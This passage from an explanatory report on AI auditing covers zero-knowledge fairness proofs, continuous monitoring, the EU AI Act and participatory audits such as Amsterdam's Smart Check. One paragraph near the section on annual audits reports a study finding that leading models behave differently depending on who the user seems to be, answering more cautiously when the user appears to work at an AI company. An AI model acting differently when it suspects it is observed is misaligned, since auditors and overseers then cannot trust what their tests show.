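The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A fault in the processor's internal software could let an attacker read the weights or forge a result. So could a side-channel attack, in which someone works out secrets from clues such as the time a calculation takes. If researchers discovered such a fault a year after the audit, nobody could be sure the result was genuine.

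### A zero-knowledge audit of the loan model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It relies on mathematics instead of a protected chip. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the loan model's approval gap between two groups is acceptably small. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give a method with three main steps:

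1. The vendor commits to its model. In the simplest version, it adds a secret random number to the weights, calculates the hash of the whole and gives the hash to the auditor. The auditor cannot work out the weights from this commitment, and the vendor cannot later find a different model that matches it.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of applications and sends them to the vendor.
3. The vendor runs the model on them and produces a proof that the committed model's approval gap on these applications is below the agreed limit. The auditor's software checks the proof and learns only whether it is valid.

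The vendor must commit to a model before it learns the test data, because otherwise it could build one that passes the test but still treats other applicants unfairly.

To account for chance, Luck and colleagues add an allowance, δ, to the permitted gap, t. The model passes if its measured gap is no more than t + 2δ. If the true gap is larger than t + 4δ, the chance that the model passes is at most:

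4 × e^(−2nδ²)

Here n is the number of applicants in the smaller group. The same formula limits the chance that a model with an acceptable gap fails. If the permitted gap is 5 percentage points and the auditor accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of each mistake, the test needs these samples:

| Allowance (δ) | Applications per group | Highest measured gap that passes | True gap a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
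| 2 points | 10,400 | 9 points | Above 13 points |
| 1 point | 41,500 | 7 points | Above 9 points |
| 0.5 points | 166,000 | 6 points | Above 7 points |

The bank's gap of 10 points would almost certainly fail the second test, but not necessarily the first. The formula is conservative because it works for any approval rates. With the usual large-sample approximation, about 12,000 applications per group would be enough for the second test. That is still more than a small bank could supply, so the auditor might need to combine applications from several of the vendor's customers.

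### How the auditor can check a hidden calculation

The vendor's software first turns the model's work into a long list of additions, multiplications and table lookups, then has to show that it did all of them correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common tool for this, the sumcheck protocol, which lets someone check a total without adding up all the parts.

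Suppose there are only four applications, and the model approves the first, third and fourth. The vendor commits to these decisions, written as 1, 0, 1 and 1, and claims a total of three approvals. A formula that gives the four decisions is:

f(x, y) = 1 − y + xy

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives f(0,0) = 1, f(0,1) = 0, f(1,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 1. The check then takes two rounds:

1. The vendor adds f(x,0) and f(x,1) and sends the result, 1 + x. The auditor checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3. The auditor then picks a random number, say 5, and calculates that 1 + x is 6 there.
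2. The vendor puts x = 5 into the formula and sends the result, 1 + 4y. The auditor checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6: 1 + 5 = 6. The auditor picks another random number, say 3, which gives 13.

Finally, the vendor uses its commitment to prove that f(5,3) really is 13.

If the vendor falsely claimed four approvals, it would have to send a different expression in the first round, such as 1 + 2x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. But at x = 5 this gives 11 instead of 6, so the vendor would have to send another false expression in the second round. The last check would then fail unless the auditor happened to pick a number at which the false expression and the true one agree. This is extremely unlikely in real systems because they choose from so many numbers.

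Each round halves the number of values left to check, so a million decisions take only about 20 rounds. The simple version above leaks some information, because the value of 1 + x at x = 0 reveals that the model approved one of the first two applicants. Zero-knowledge versions use random numbers to hide such details. The vendor also has to use similar checks on the model's calculations to prove that the decisions came from the committed model.

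### What proofs cost

Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one can take thousands of times as long as running the model. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for fast, approximate arithmetic, while these proofs need exact arithmetic, often with very large numbers. The software must also account for every intermediate value.

The computing time is already manageable for a small loan model. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a neural network with 7,800 parameters, trained on German credit data. A workstation took 0.74 seconds to prove one decision and 0.15 seconds to check the proof. Proving the decision took about 100,000 times as long as making it, but only because making it took a few millionths of a second.

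Proving many decisions together takes less time per decision. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured this as a baseline for its own method. On one core of a laptop processor, proving 1,000 decisions by a small credit model took 0.87 seconds, and proving 45,222 decisions by a slightly deeper model that predicts income took about 40 seconds. At that rate, the 83,000 decisions in the second test above would take little more than a minute.

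FairZK calculates a fairness score from the model's weights and general statistics about the population, so it doesn't have to prove individual decisions. This let Zhang and colleagues handle a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. But the score is only a very loose upper limit on the approval gap. One credit model had a true gap of 0.014 (1.4 percentage points) and a score of 301, even though no gap can be larger than 1. The scores may help to compare similar models, but they cannot prove that the loan model's gap is below 5 percentage points.

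Large language models are much more expensive. These measurements come from different computers and cover different tasks, so they show only the rough scale:

| Model | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens (words or parts of words) | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One run of the model | 388 seconds |
| 13 billion parameters | One run on 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one A100 graphics processor |
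| 13 billion parameters | The main operations in a 512-token test | 131 seconds on one A100 |

The first result is from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the second from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and the third from Xia and colleagues' review. The last is from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), whose method resembles the loan audit because it tests a committed model on inputs an auditor chooses. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or roughly half an hour for the largest model.

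Proving times are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) compares several systems by proving time per parameter per token. The older zkLLM, which produced the 803-second result, took 30.2 trillionths of a second, while the newer FlashProve took 0.56 trillionths and also kept the model hidden. At these rates, proving a test of 1,000 prompts of 1,024 tokens each on a 13-billion-parameter model would take about four and a half days with zkLLM and two hours with FlashProve. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware. Sable's own proofs of a 32-billion-parameter model are about as fast as FlashProve's, but they do not yet hide the weights.

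Xia and colleagues also list a commercial system, Attestable, that proved 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. A developer could therefore afford to prove the results of a limited test on a model of this size, though proving every answer a popular chatbot gives would still be expensive.

Some methods save time by proving less. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation of randomly chosen layers of a model. It worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, but that result comes from a single run. If a company cheated in one of 80 layers and the auditor checked eight, the auditor would have a 10% chance of catching it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks random paths through the model. Its proofs take milliseconds instead of minutes, but they include some of the model's weights, so a company with valuable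 weights might still want a confidentiality agreement.

Proving how a company trained its model is harder. Xia and colleagues report that it takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take more than 33 hours, even though fine-tuning is usually a small part of training.

### What a valid proof leaves open

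A valid proof does not show that the test data are genuine. If the bank supplies the applications, it could leave out the self-employed people whom the model often refuses, or record some applicants in the wrong group. The vendor could then produce a valid proof about a misleading sample. An auditor needs to get the applications from a reliable source and check some of them against the bank's records.

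The vendor also proves only what the auditor asks it to. The approval gap could be below 5 points while the model makes far more mistakes about one group than the other. An auditor who can examine the weights and documents might find a fault that nobody had thought to test for, but a zero-knowledge audit doesn't allow that kind of search. It therefore works best once people have agreed on a clear question, and on-site review is a better way to find out which questions to ask.

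Rounding can also introduce errors, because proof software usually works with a rounded copy of the model. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite errors of up to 0.1%, which is 0.6 points for a loan score near the cut-off of 600. That is enough to turn a narrow refusal into an approval, so the auditor should check that rounding does not change many decisions.

Finally, the vendor can commit to a fair model but run a different one for customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. Secure hardware can help by attesting to which model the live service runs. The vendor could also attach a proof to every decision that the score came from the committed model. At 0.74 seconds each, proofs for 100,000 applicants would take one workstation about 21 hours, so a bank could reasonably require them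 in its contract.

Even those proofs would not have helped the woman the bank refused in March. The model calculated her score correctly, but from the wrong income, so the proof would have been valid.

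## Keeping audit findings valid as systems change

Suppose an auditor reports in June that a bank's loan model treats men and women alike. By December the bank may be using a different system. An auditor can prepare for this by stating the conditions under which a finding holds.

| What changes | Example | Condition to attach to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor retrains it on newer loans and releases version 4.3 | The bank uses version 4.2 |
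| The surrounding software | A redesigned form sends a blank debt box to the model as zero | The form and its connection to the model stay as tested |
| The users | The bank starts advertising to students, who were rare among past borrowers | No more than 10% of applicants are students |
| The use | The bank also uses the score to set credit card limits | The score decides only personal loans |

Only the retrained model gets a new version number, so the bank would miss the other changes if it called the auditor back only for new versions.

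### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want every certification to list conditions like these and to define a material change, one large enough to need a new review. After such a change, the certification is not fully valid again until an auditor has reviewed the change. A certification could also expire on a fixed date. Similarly, in aviation, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to have its approval amended.

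How often auditors check something should depend on how fast it changes. At the bank, they might check once or twice a year on things that change slowly, such as who is responsible for the model and how staff handle faults. A new version, a serious incident or a run of complaints from affected people would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor things that can change daily, such as approval rates and the model's input data.

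Deciding which changes are material is the hard part. Financial auditors have established thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have not agreed on any. For the loan model, the auditor could run version 4.3 on the applications used to test version 4.2 and keep the finding if fewer than 1% of decisions change. But those changes could all affect self-employed applicants, so the auditor should also set limits for particular groups.

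### From financial audits to AI

Continuous auditing means checking controls and risks automatically as work goes on, instead of at scheduled intervals. In 1991, Miklos Vasarhelyi and Fern Halper described an early version they had developed at AT&T's Bell Laboratories for the company's large billing systems. Matti Minkkinen and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2022. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) takes its definition of the term from a 2006 work by David Coderre.

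With monitoring software, auditors can find a problem within days, and staff don't have to keep answering requests for the same documents. But the company has to build and maintain the software, and internal audit teams often lack the technical skills to use it.

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) proposes an infrastructure with four services. One helps the auditor choose questions, and another identifies which records would answer those questions and how to collect them. A third stores the records in a common format, and the last lets people search them and produce reports.

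The design draws on two projects, one of which helped a federal agency extract information from environmental permits. The system's operators wanted to know how confident the model was about each type of information over time, so the software collected version numbers, times, confidence values and users' corrections. A similar tool at the bank could use the existing logs to track how often loan officers overrule the score.

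Waltersdorfer and colleagues have built a prototype covering part of the design but have not fully evaluated it. They also do not specify when the software should raise an alert or who should respond. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) asks companies to set alert thresholds, name the staff who handle alerts and decide in advance whom those staff should call. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that companies should reset the thresholds after major changes and have people review the most serious alerts.

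At the bank, an alarm could notify the manager responsible for the model if average recorded income suddenly fell. The manager would check the form first and call the vendor if the form was working. The alarm could have exposed the confusion between monthly and yearly income soon after January.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Frequent checks create a statistical problem. Suppose 10% of new borrowers were missing a payment in their first three months at the time of the audit, and the auditor wants to know if this rate rises. The auditor uses early missed payments as a proxy because it can take years to learn whether someone repays a loan.

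Each month the auditor looks at 100 borrowers and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95^12 = 0.46, or 46%

If the auditor tracked ten unrelated measures, there would be 120 tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may start to ignore real ones.

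The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each monthly test then has a false-alarm rate of at most 0.42%, and it takes 20 missed payments among the 100 borrowers to raise an alarm, instead of 16. This makes real problems harder to detect. If the true rate rose to 15%, the original test would have a 43% chance of detecting the increase each month, but the stricter one only 11%. The auditor would wait about nine months on average for an alarm, because each test uses none of the evidence from earlier months.

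A sequential test accumulates evidence instead. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains one kind by imagining a gambler who bets that something has changed, in a game that is fair if nothing has. The gambler starts with €1. To detect a rise from 10% to 15%, the auditor updates the gambler's money after each borrower:

- If the borrower missed a payment, multiply by 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5.
- If the borrower did not, multiply by 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.944.

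If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. The auditor raises an alarm if the money reaches €20, which is €1 divided by the permitted false-alarm rate of 5%. Ville's inequality, a theorem that *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) also relies on, guarantees that the chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 5% if the rate is still 10%. The auditor can therefore check every month, or after every borrower, without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

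The drawback is some delay. Suppose the rate rises to 15% at the start, and exactly 15 of every 100 borrowers miss a payment. The gambler has €3.40 after one month, €11.60 after two and €39.30 after three, so the alarm comes in the third month.

The alarm would take longer if the rise began later. After six normal months, the gambler would have less than a cent left, and the alarm would come eight months after the rise. The auditor can reduce this delay by dividing the €1 into 12 equal bets and starting one each month. The alarm would then come in the fourth month after the rise, and the guarantee would still hold because an average of fair bets is also fair.

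A delay of three or four months may be acceptable for a small increase in missed payments, but not for a fault that could kill someone, where a single confirmed case should trigger a review. An alarm also does not prove the model is at fault, since a recession could make more borrowers miss payments. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend checking automated alerts before treating them as evidence that a system has become less reliable.

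These tests are not yet standard practice in AI monitoring. Even *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which recommends sequential methods for systems whose real outcomes arrive late, uses simple thresholds in its own evaluation.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Before releasing a high-risk system, a vendor must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

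*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) quotes the central part of the definition, a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". According to *Update Opacity* (2026), an unplanned change counts if it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives two examples of changes that may affect compliance, a new operating system and a new software architecture. It also calls for a new assessment when the system's intended purpose changes.

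Retraining the loan model could therefore require a new assessment if the vendor had not planned for it. Advertising to students probably would not, because it would not modify the system. If the bank makes a substantial modification itself, it may take on the vendor's duties, as datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains.

Under the Act, when a system keeps learning after release, changes that the vendor specified in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception is sensible for a model that updates itself every night, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that a vendor may be able to predict the limits of a model's drift without knowing where it will end up, and that the Commission had not said whether such drift is "foreseen". In June, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*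 (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

The loan model's vendor would carry out any new conformity assessment itself, because among the high-risk uses the Act lists, the European Union currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems.

*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises the Act for not stating how confident anyone should be in an assessment or when the assessment expires. It proposes treating any change to a system's recorded configuration as a substantial modification. That would remove the uncertainty, but a vendor that updates its software every week could need 52 assessments a year. It would be better to record every change automatically and reassess the system only when a change crosses a limit set in advance.

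The exemption for systems already on the market ends when their design changes significantly, so the loan model's vendor has a reason to postpone major improvements.

### Monitoring after release

The Act also requires vendors to monitor their systems after release. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, they must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies. Monitoring could reveal that the loan model does badly with students even though neither the bank nor the vendor has changed it.

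The vendor depends partly on the bank for these data, because it may know how many scores it produced, but only the bank knows who repaid. The vendor's contract should specify which results the bank will share and how often. Vendors of police systems face a larger gap in their data, because the European Commission's *Recital 155* excludes law enforcement agencies' sensitive operational data from the vendor's monitoring. The vendor of a face recognition system like the one in Buenos Aires might never see the searches that would reveal its misuse.

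Each vendor must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for these plans, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements apply to credit-scoring companies. The change lets each vendor design a plan that suits its product, but it may make the plans harder for regulators to compare.

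### Annual audits and faster releases

Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and auditing one takes two months. If the auditor examines every model, each report will be current for only two of the four months before the next release. With one audit a year, the report will be current for two months out of twelve. This release pace is realistic, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about four months apart in 2025.

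An annual audit is still useful for checking things that outlast a single model, such as whether managers listen to safety staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends combining yearly reviews with more frequent audits of the fastest-changing risks and automated monitoring where it causes little disruption. Laws that require only a yearly audit, such as the one in Illinois, would work better if they also required a review after each major release.

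Automated monitoring also has limits. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes a study by the non-profit lab Transluce, which found that leading models behave slightly differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, concludes that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect that it is being tested. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use do not help auditors anticipate new problems. Auditors need both samples of real use, to measure how often known faults occur in practice, and designed tests, which can expose a fault before it harms anyone.

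### When the auditor is always there

An auditor that monitors a system constantly may come to share responsibility for it. If only the auditor's software detects faults in the loan model, the bank may stop looking for them, and the auditor will be judging a safeguard it runs itself. After a failure, the bank could also say that the auditor saw the same figures and did not object.

Auditors who work inside a company also face a social risk. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks would find it hard to criticise people who had become their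 friends.

These are good reasons to divide the work. The bank and the vendor should run the monitoring, respond to alarms and decide how to fix faults. The auditor should check that the monitoring works, for example by feeding false incomes into a test copy of the system to see whether anyone notices. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting, so an auditor could report that the bank's income check had failed but could not be paid to design a new one. Changing the auditor's staff every few years would also make close friendships between auditors and the people they audit less likely.

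An auditor who sees a serious alarm and says nothing should share the blame. The audit contract could make such silence less likely by requiring the auditor to tell the regulator about any serious alarm that the bank leaves unanswered for ten working days.

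## Involving affected people throughout an audit

Monitoring software can show that a bank is refusing loans to more students, but not what those students do next. Some may borrow from relatives and others from expensive payday lenders, and an auditor will find out only by asking them. Affected people can also help earlier, when the auditor is deciding what to test.

### What participation lets people change

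Organisations use the word "participation" for anything from sending out a leaflet to giving people a right of refusal. The important difference is how much influence participants have.

| Degree | What it would mean at the bank | What applicants can change |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | The bank tells applicants about the audit and sends them the results | Nothing directly |
| Consulting | The auditor asks applicants what to test, then decides alone | Whatever the auditor chooses to accept |
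| Sharing decisions | The auditor and the applicants' representatives must agree on the criteria | The criteria, if the auditor agrees |
| Holding a veto | The bank cannot use the model if the representatives refuse | Whether the model goes into use |

In 1969 the American policy adviser Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder. She classed informing and consulting as tokenism because officials can do both and still ignore what they hear. This is a little harsh on informing, since people can't complain about being scored by a model unless they know it happened. But her criticism is fair when organisations consult people and claim to have given them a share in the decision.

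A veto can let some affected people decide for others. Suppose a loan model approves 2,000 people a year whom loan officers would have refused, and refuses 500 whom they would have approved. A panel drawn from the 500 might block the model, and the 2,000 would lose their loans without having had a say. A veto is easier to defend if an elected body holds it, or if everyone on the panel faces the same risk.

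### From scope to re-audit

| Step | What loan applicants could contribute | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Branch staff discourage some people from applying, so the bank's log leaves them out | A plain description of the whole process before the auditor fixes the scope |
| Criteria | Whether a wrongful refusal is worse than a loan someone cannot repay | Training in what each possible measure counts |
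| Testing | Unusual but real cases, such as seasonal pay | Their own records, a test version of the model and payment for their time |
| Interpretation | Why many recently divorced women have short credit histories | The results, before the auditor writes the conclusion |
| Remedy | Whether a new decision is enough for someone who has already lost a flat | A written answer to each proposal |
| Re-audit | Whether the repair worked, and what has gone wrong since | A permanent contact and continued payment |

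Few people can afford to do this work unpaid. If a panel of 12 applicants met six times a year, with three hours of reading before each three-hour meeting, paying them €30 an hour would cost 12 people × 6 meetings × 6 hours × €30 = €12,960 a year. By comparison, Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their most basic audit of a leading AI company would cost at least $300,000.

The training does not need to cover machine learning. Panel members have to understand what an error rate measures, but not how the vendor calculated the model's weights. Access to records is harder to arrange, and some people want far more of it than organisations usually give. In a Dutch doctoral thesis, Kersing (2026) presents a citizen called Ceylan, who demands that people on benefits be able to see every file, notification and note their municipality keeps about them.

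For each of the panel's proposals, the auditor or the bank would state in writing whether it accepted the idea and why, which would take very little work. Without that record, outsiders cannot tell whether the panel changed anything.

### Why one consultation may not be enough

Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors should keep affected people involved instead of consulting them once. They reason that an audit can catch only the harms it covers, and nobody can foresee all of an AI system's effects on society. Those effects also change as the system gains abilities and people find new uses for it, so a list of concerns from a single consultation will go out of date. Because a system can help some people while it harms others, both groups need representatives when auditors decide what to examine.

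New York's hiring audits compare candidates only by sex and race, so they don't measure discrimination against older or disabled people.

Harms and uses also change. Manheim and colleagues recall that people assumed language models could not carry out long plans until early 2023, when a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together to do so. This is less true of a program like Spain's BOSCO, which applies fixed public rules, so a thorough consultation about it might stay valid until the law changes.

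However, change alone justifies only continued monitoring, which software can often do faster than a panel. Continuing to involve affected people makes sense only if they also notice things that nobody is measuring, such as the refused students' payday loans. A standing panel is therefore most useful if it can add measures to the monitoring as well as comment on existing ones.

The claim that beneficiaries need representatives also has some support. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where queer participants criticised therapy chatbots aimed at queer young people. But they accepted that such a chatbot might do more good than harm for someone with no safe way to see a therapist. An auditor who spoke only to people a chatbot had hurt could miss this.

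The two sides need not have the same number of seats on the panel. The bank and the vendor already employ people to explain the model's benefits, but people harmed by algorithms rarely have a voice in setting standards, as Manheim and colleagues observe. Some refused applicants do not know that a model scored them, so they will not volunteer. The auditor would have to find them in the bank's log and invite them.

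### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of the usual advice on responsible AI when it built Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the full account.

Officials investigating a welfare applicant can request bank records and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. In more than half of cases, they find no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would let officials investigate fewer people and find more errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

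The model was fairly easy to read. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of addresses, and left out gender and nationality. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, consulted the firm Deloitte and its own data protection officer, and later gave journalists several versions of the model.

In autumn 2021, staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represented the city's welfare clients. The council remained unpersuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The council considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to treating age as a sign of possible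 fraud and to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on. When it tested the model on recent applications in May 2022, it found strong bias. It also checked its caseworkers for bias and found that they were biased in a different direction. Few organisations do this check before they automate a decision.

| Who or what chose the cases | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
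|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (14% more often), people without Dutch citizenship (30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as often) |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Men, but the gaps by nationality had mostly gone |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (22% more often than men) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the first model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. For example, among applications that had needed investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality.

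As with COMPAS, whether the model was fair depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports explains that the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33% of the non-Dutch applicants and 40% of the Dutch ones, so by that measure it treated Dutch people worse. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice is a judgement about which harm matters more, and welfare clients are at least as well placed as data scientists to make it.

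The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The national register, algoritmes.overheid.nl, lists the pilot as running from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the model checked all new applications from June to August. According to the investigation, the model flagged more people than before and was hardly better at finding the applications that needed attention.

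The city's own account differs. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city could not compare the two methods directly because the model had replaced the old one during the pilot. Neither conclusion about performance is therefore very reliable.

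Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have flagged fewer people by raising the cut-off score. In the training data, more than half the cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The bias was harder to explain or fix.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

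### What the clients' council changed

Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the Participation Council with valuable input on the model's design and use. The change in variables supports this, but the council mainly asked the city to stop the experiment, and the city ran the pilot anyway. In the terms used above, Amsterdam consulted its welfare clients but did not share the decision with them.

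Elected politicians had little more influence at first. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, learned of the pilot in the month it was due to begin and felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The city stopped the project 20 months after the clients asked it to. Groot Wassink explained that he could not have justified a biased algorithm, one of the dangers the clients had raised. But he acted after seeing the pilot's results, so it is unclear whether their letter influenced his decision. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check and thought its members were afraid of another scandal.

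A veto would have spared applicants from the pilot, but the city might then have learned less about the bias in its caseworkers' method, which it went back to using. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who helped found a group for women on welfare, was not surprised by either result. She said the clients had always thought the existing system discriminated.

The clients could have helped with the later tests if they had still been taking part. The city did not check whether its model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports found that parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the correction for nationality had made this worse. A council that included benefit recipients might well have asked about parents, but it had withdrawn two months before the city found the first model's bias. The city abolished the council in 2024.

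Van der Vliet and other advocates also wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. A bias test cannot show which system the city should build, because it evaluates only the one the city has already chosen.

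### An audit shaped by Uber drivers

Uber drivers in Britain had more influence over an audit of their pay. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with drivers and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, and stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid. Many drivers suspected that Uber was taking more. Uber replied that its share had stayed stable on average.

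In one audit, 258 Uber drivers used their rights under data protection law to get their records from the company, covering more than 1.5 million trips. The researchers showed early charts to 15 drivers and asked them what to measure. The drivers cared about time spent waiting for a job, which Uber does not count as work but an employment tribunal does. In the year after dynamic pricing began, average hourly pay after inflation fell by 3% under Uber's definition of work, from £37.01 to £35.91. With waiting time included, it fell by 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06.

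The audit also showed how Uber's average could be right while most drivers were worse off. Uber's mean share was still 25%, but its median share had risen to 29%. For example, if Uber takes 36%, 32%, 29%, 23% and 5% of five fares, the mean is 25% and the median is 29%. If those fares were £40, £30, £20, £10 and £10 respectively, Uber would keep £32.60 of the £110, or nearly 30%. In the real data, Binns and colleagues also found that Uber took larger shares of more expensive trips. For each hour a driver spent on a trip, Uber kept 38% more than it had before March 2022. Of 114 drivers with records for the years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards.

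The drivers could not determine why. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed during this time, and Uber's data did not show its share for the year before dynamic pricing. The volunteers were a small part of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers and may have had more complaints than most.

Binns and colleagues also conclude that dynamic pricing made pay less predictable, but the evidence is mixed. A model trained on trips from 2022 predicted pay in 2023 very badly, yet one trained on trips from 2017 did quite well.

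### What users notice and what they miss

In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 students used a purpose-built website to audit Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. After a short introduction, they had 40 minutes to try prompts, then three weeks for optional online discussion of their findings. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until seeing them beside pictures of "Indian people", which were much better quality.

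Ten people who evaluate AI in industry found the reports useful, especially the explanations of why an image was harmful and to whom. Deng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which disabled people reviewed AI images and found that the images tended to show disabled people as lonely, incapable and in wheelchairs. Someone without a disability could notice this too, but might think it was accurate.

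The students also had blind spots. Race and gender made up 69% of the labels they gave to affected groups, and nobody submitted a report about income and age together, for instance. Deng and colleagues chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised people with an early version of the tool, so the study cannot show what those people would have found.

AI can help users search more widely for failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without AI agents that suggested tests and drafted reports. With the agents' help, the average share of attempts that exposed a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But participants often accepted the agents' judgements and drafts with few changes. This is a serious drawback, because the reason to involve users is to get their own judgement.

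Pranav and colleagues asked 16 queer people with technical backgrounds to examine descriptions of typical systems in groups of four. The systems included a chatbot funded by advertising and a filter for sexual images. In every case, the participants traced harms back to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. For the image filter, they asked who had decided what counts as "sexually explicit". Auditors who tested only the filter's accuracy would take that definition for granted.

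The groups had only 30 minutes for their analysis, and their worksheets asked about each stage of development, which may have led them to similar conclusions. Pranav and colleagues also did not commission a technical audit of the same systems for comparison, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot prove that their method finds harms that experts miss. Deng and colleagues did not make this comparison either. The Uber audit is more convincing on this point because anyone can check that the drivers' choice of measure changed the result.

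Affected people are least able to find harms that they do not feel. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that user audits concentrate on bad experiences people can report, and may miss harms that develop as someone uses a personalised tool. Similarly, a borrower would struggle to notice that a bank charges her slightly more than her neighbour, because she never sees her neighbour's offer, but an auditor with the bank's records could quickly find the difference.

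### What the formal procedures require

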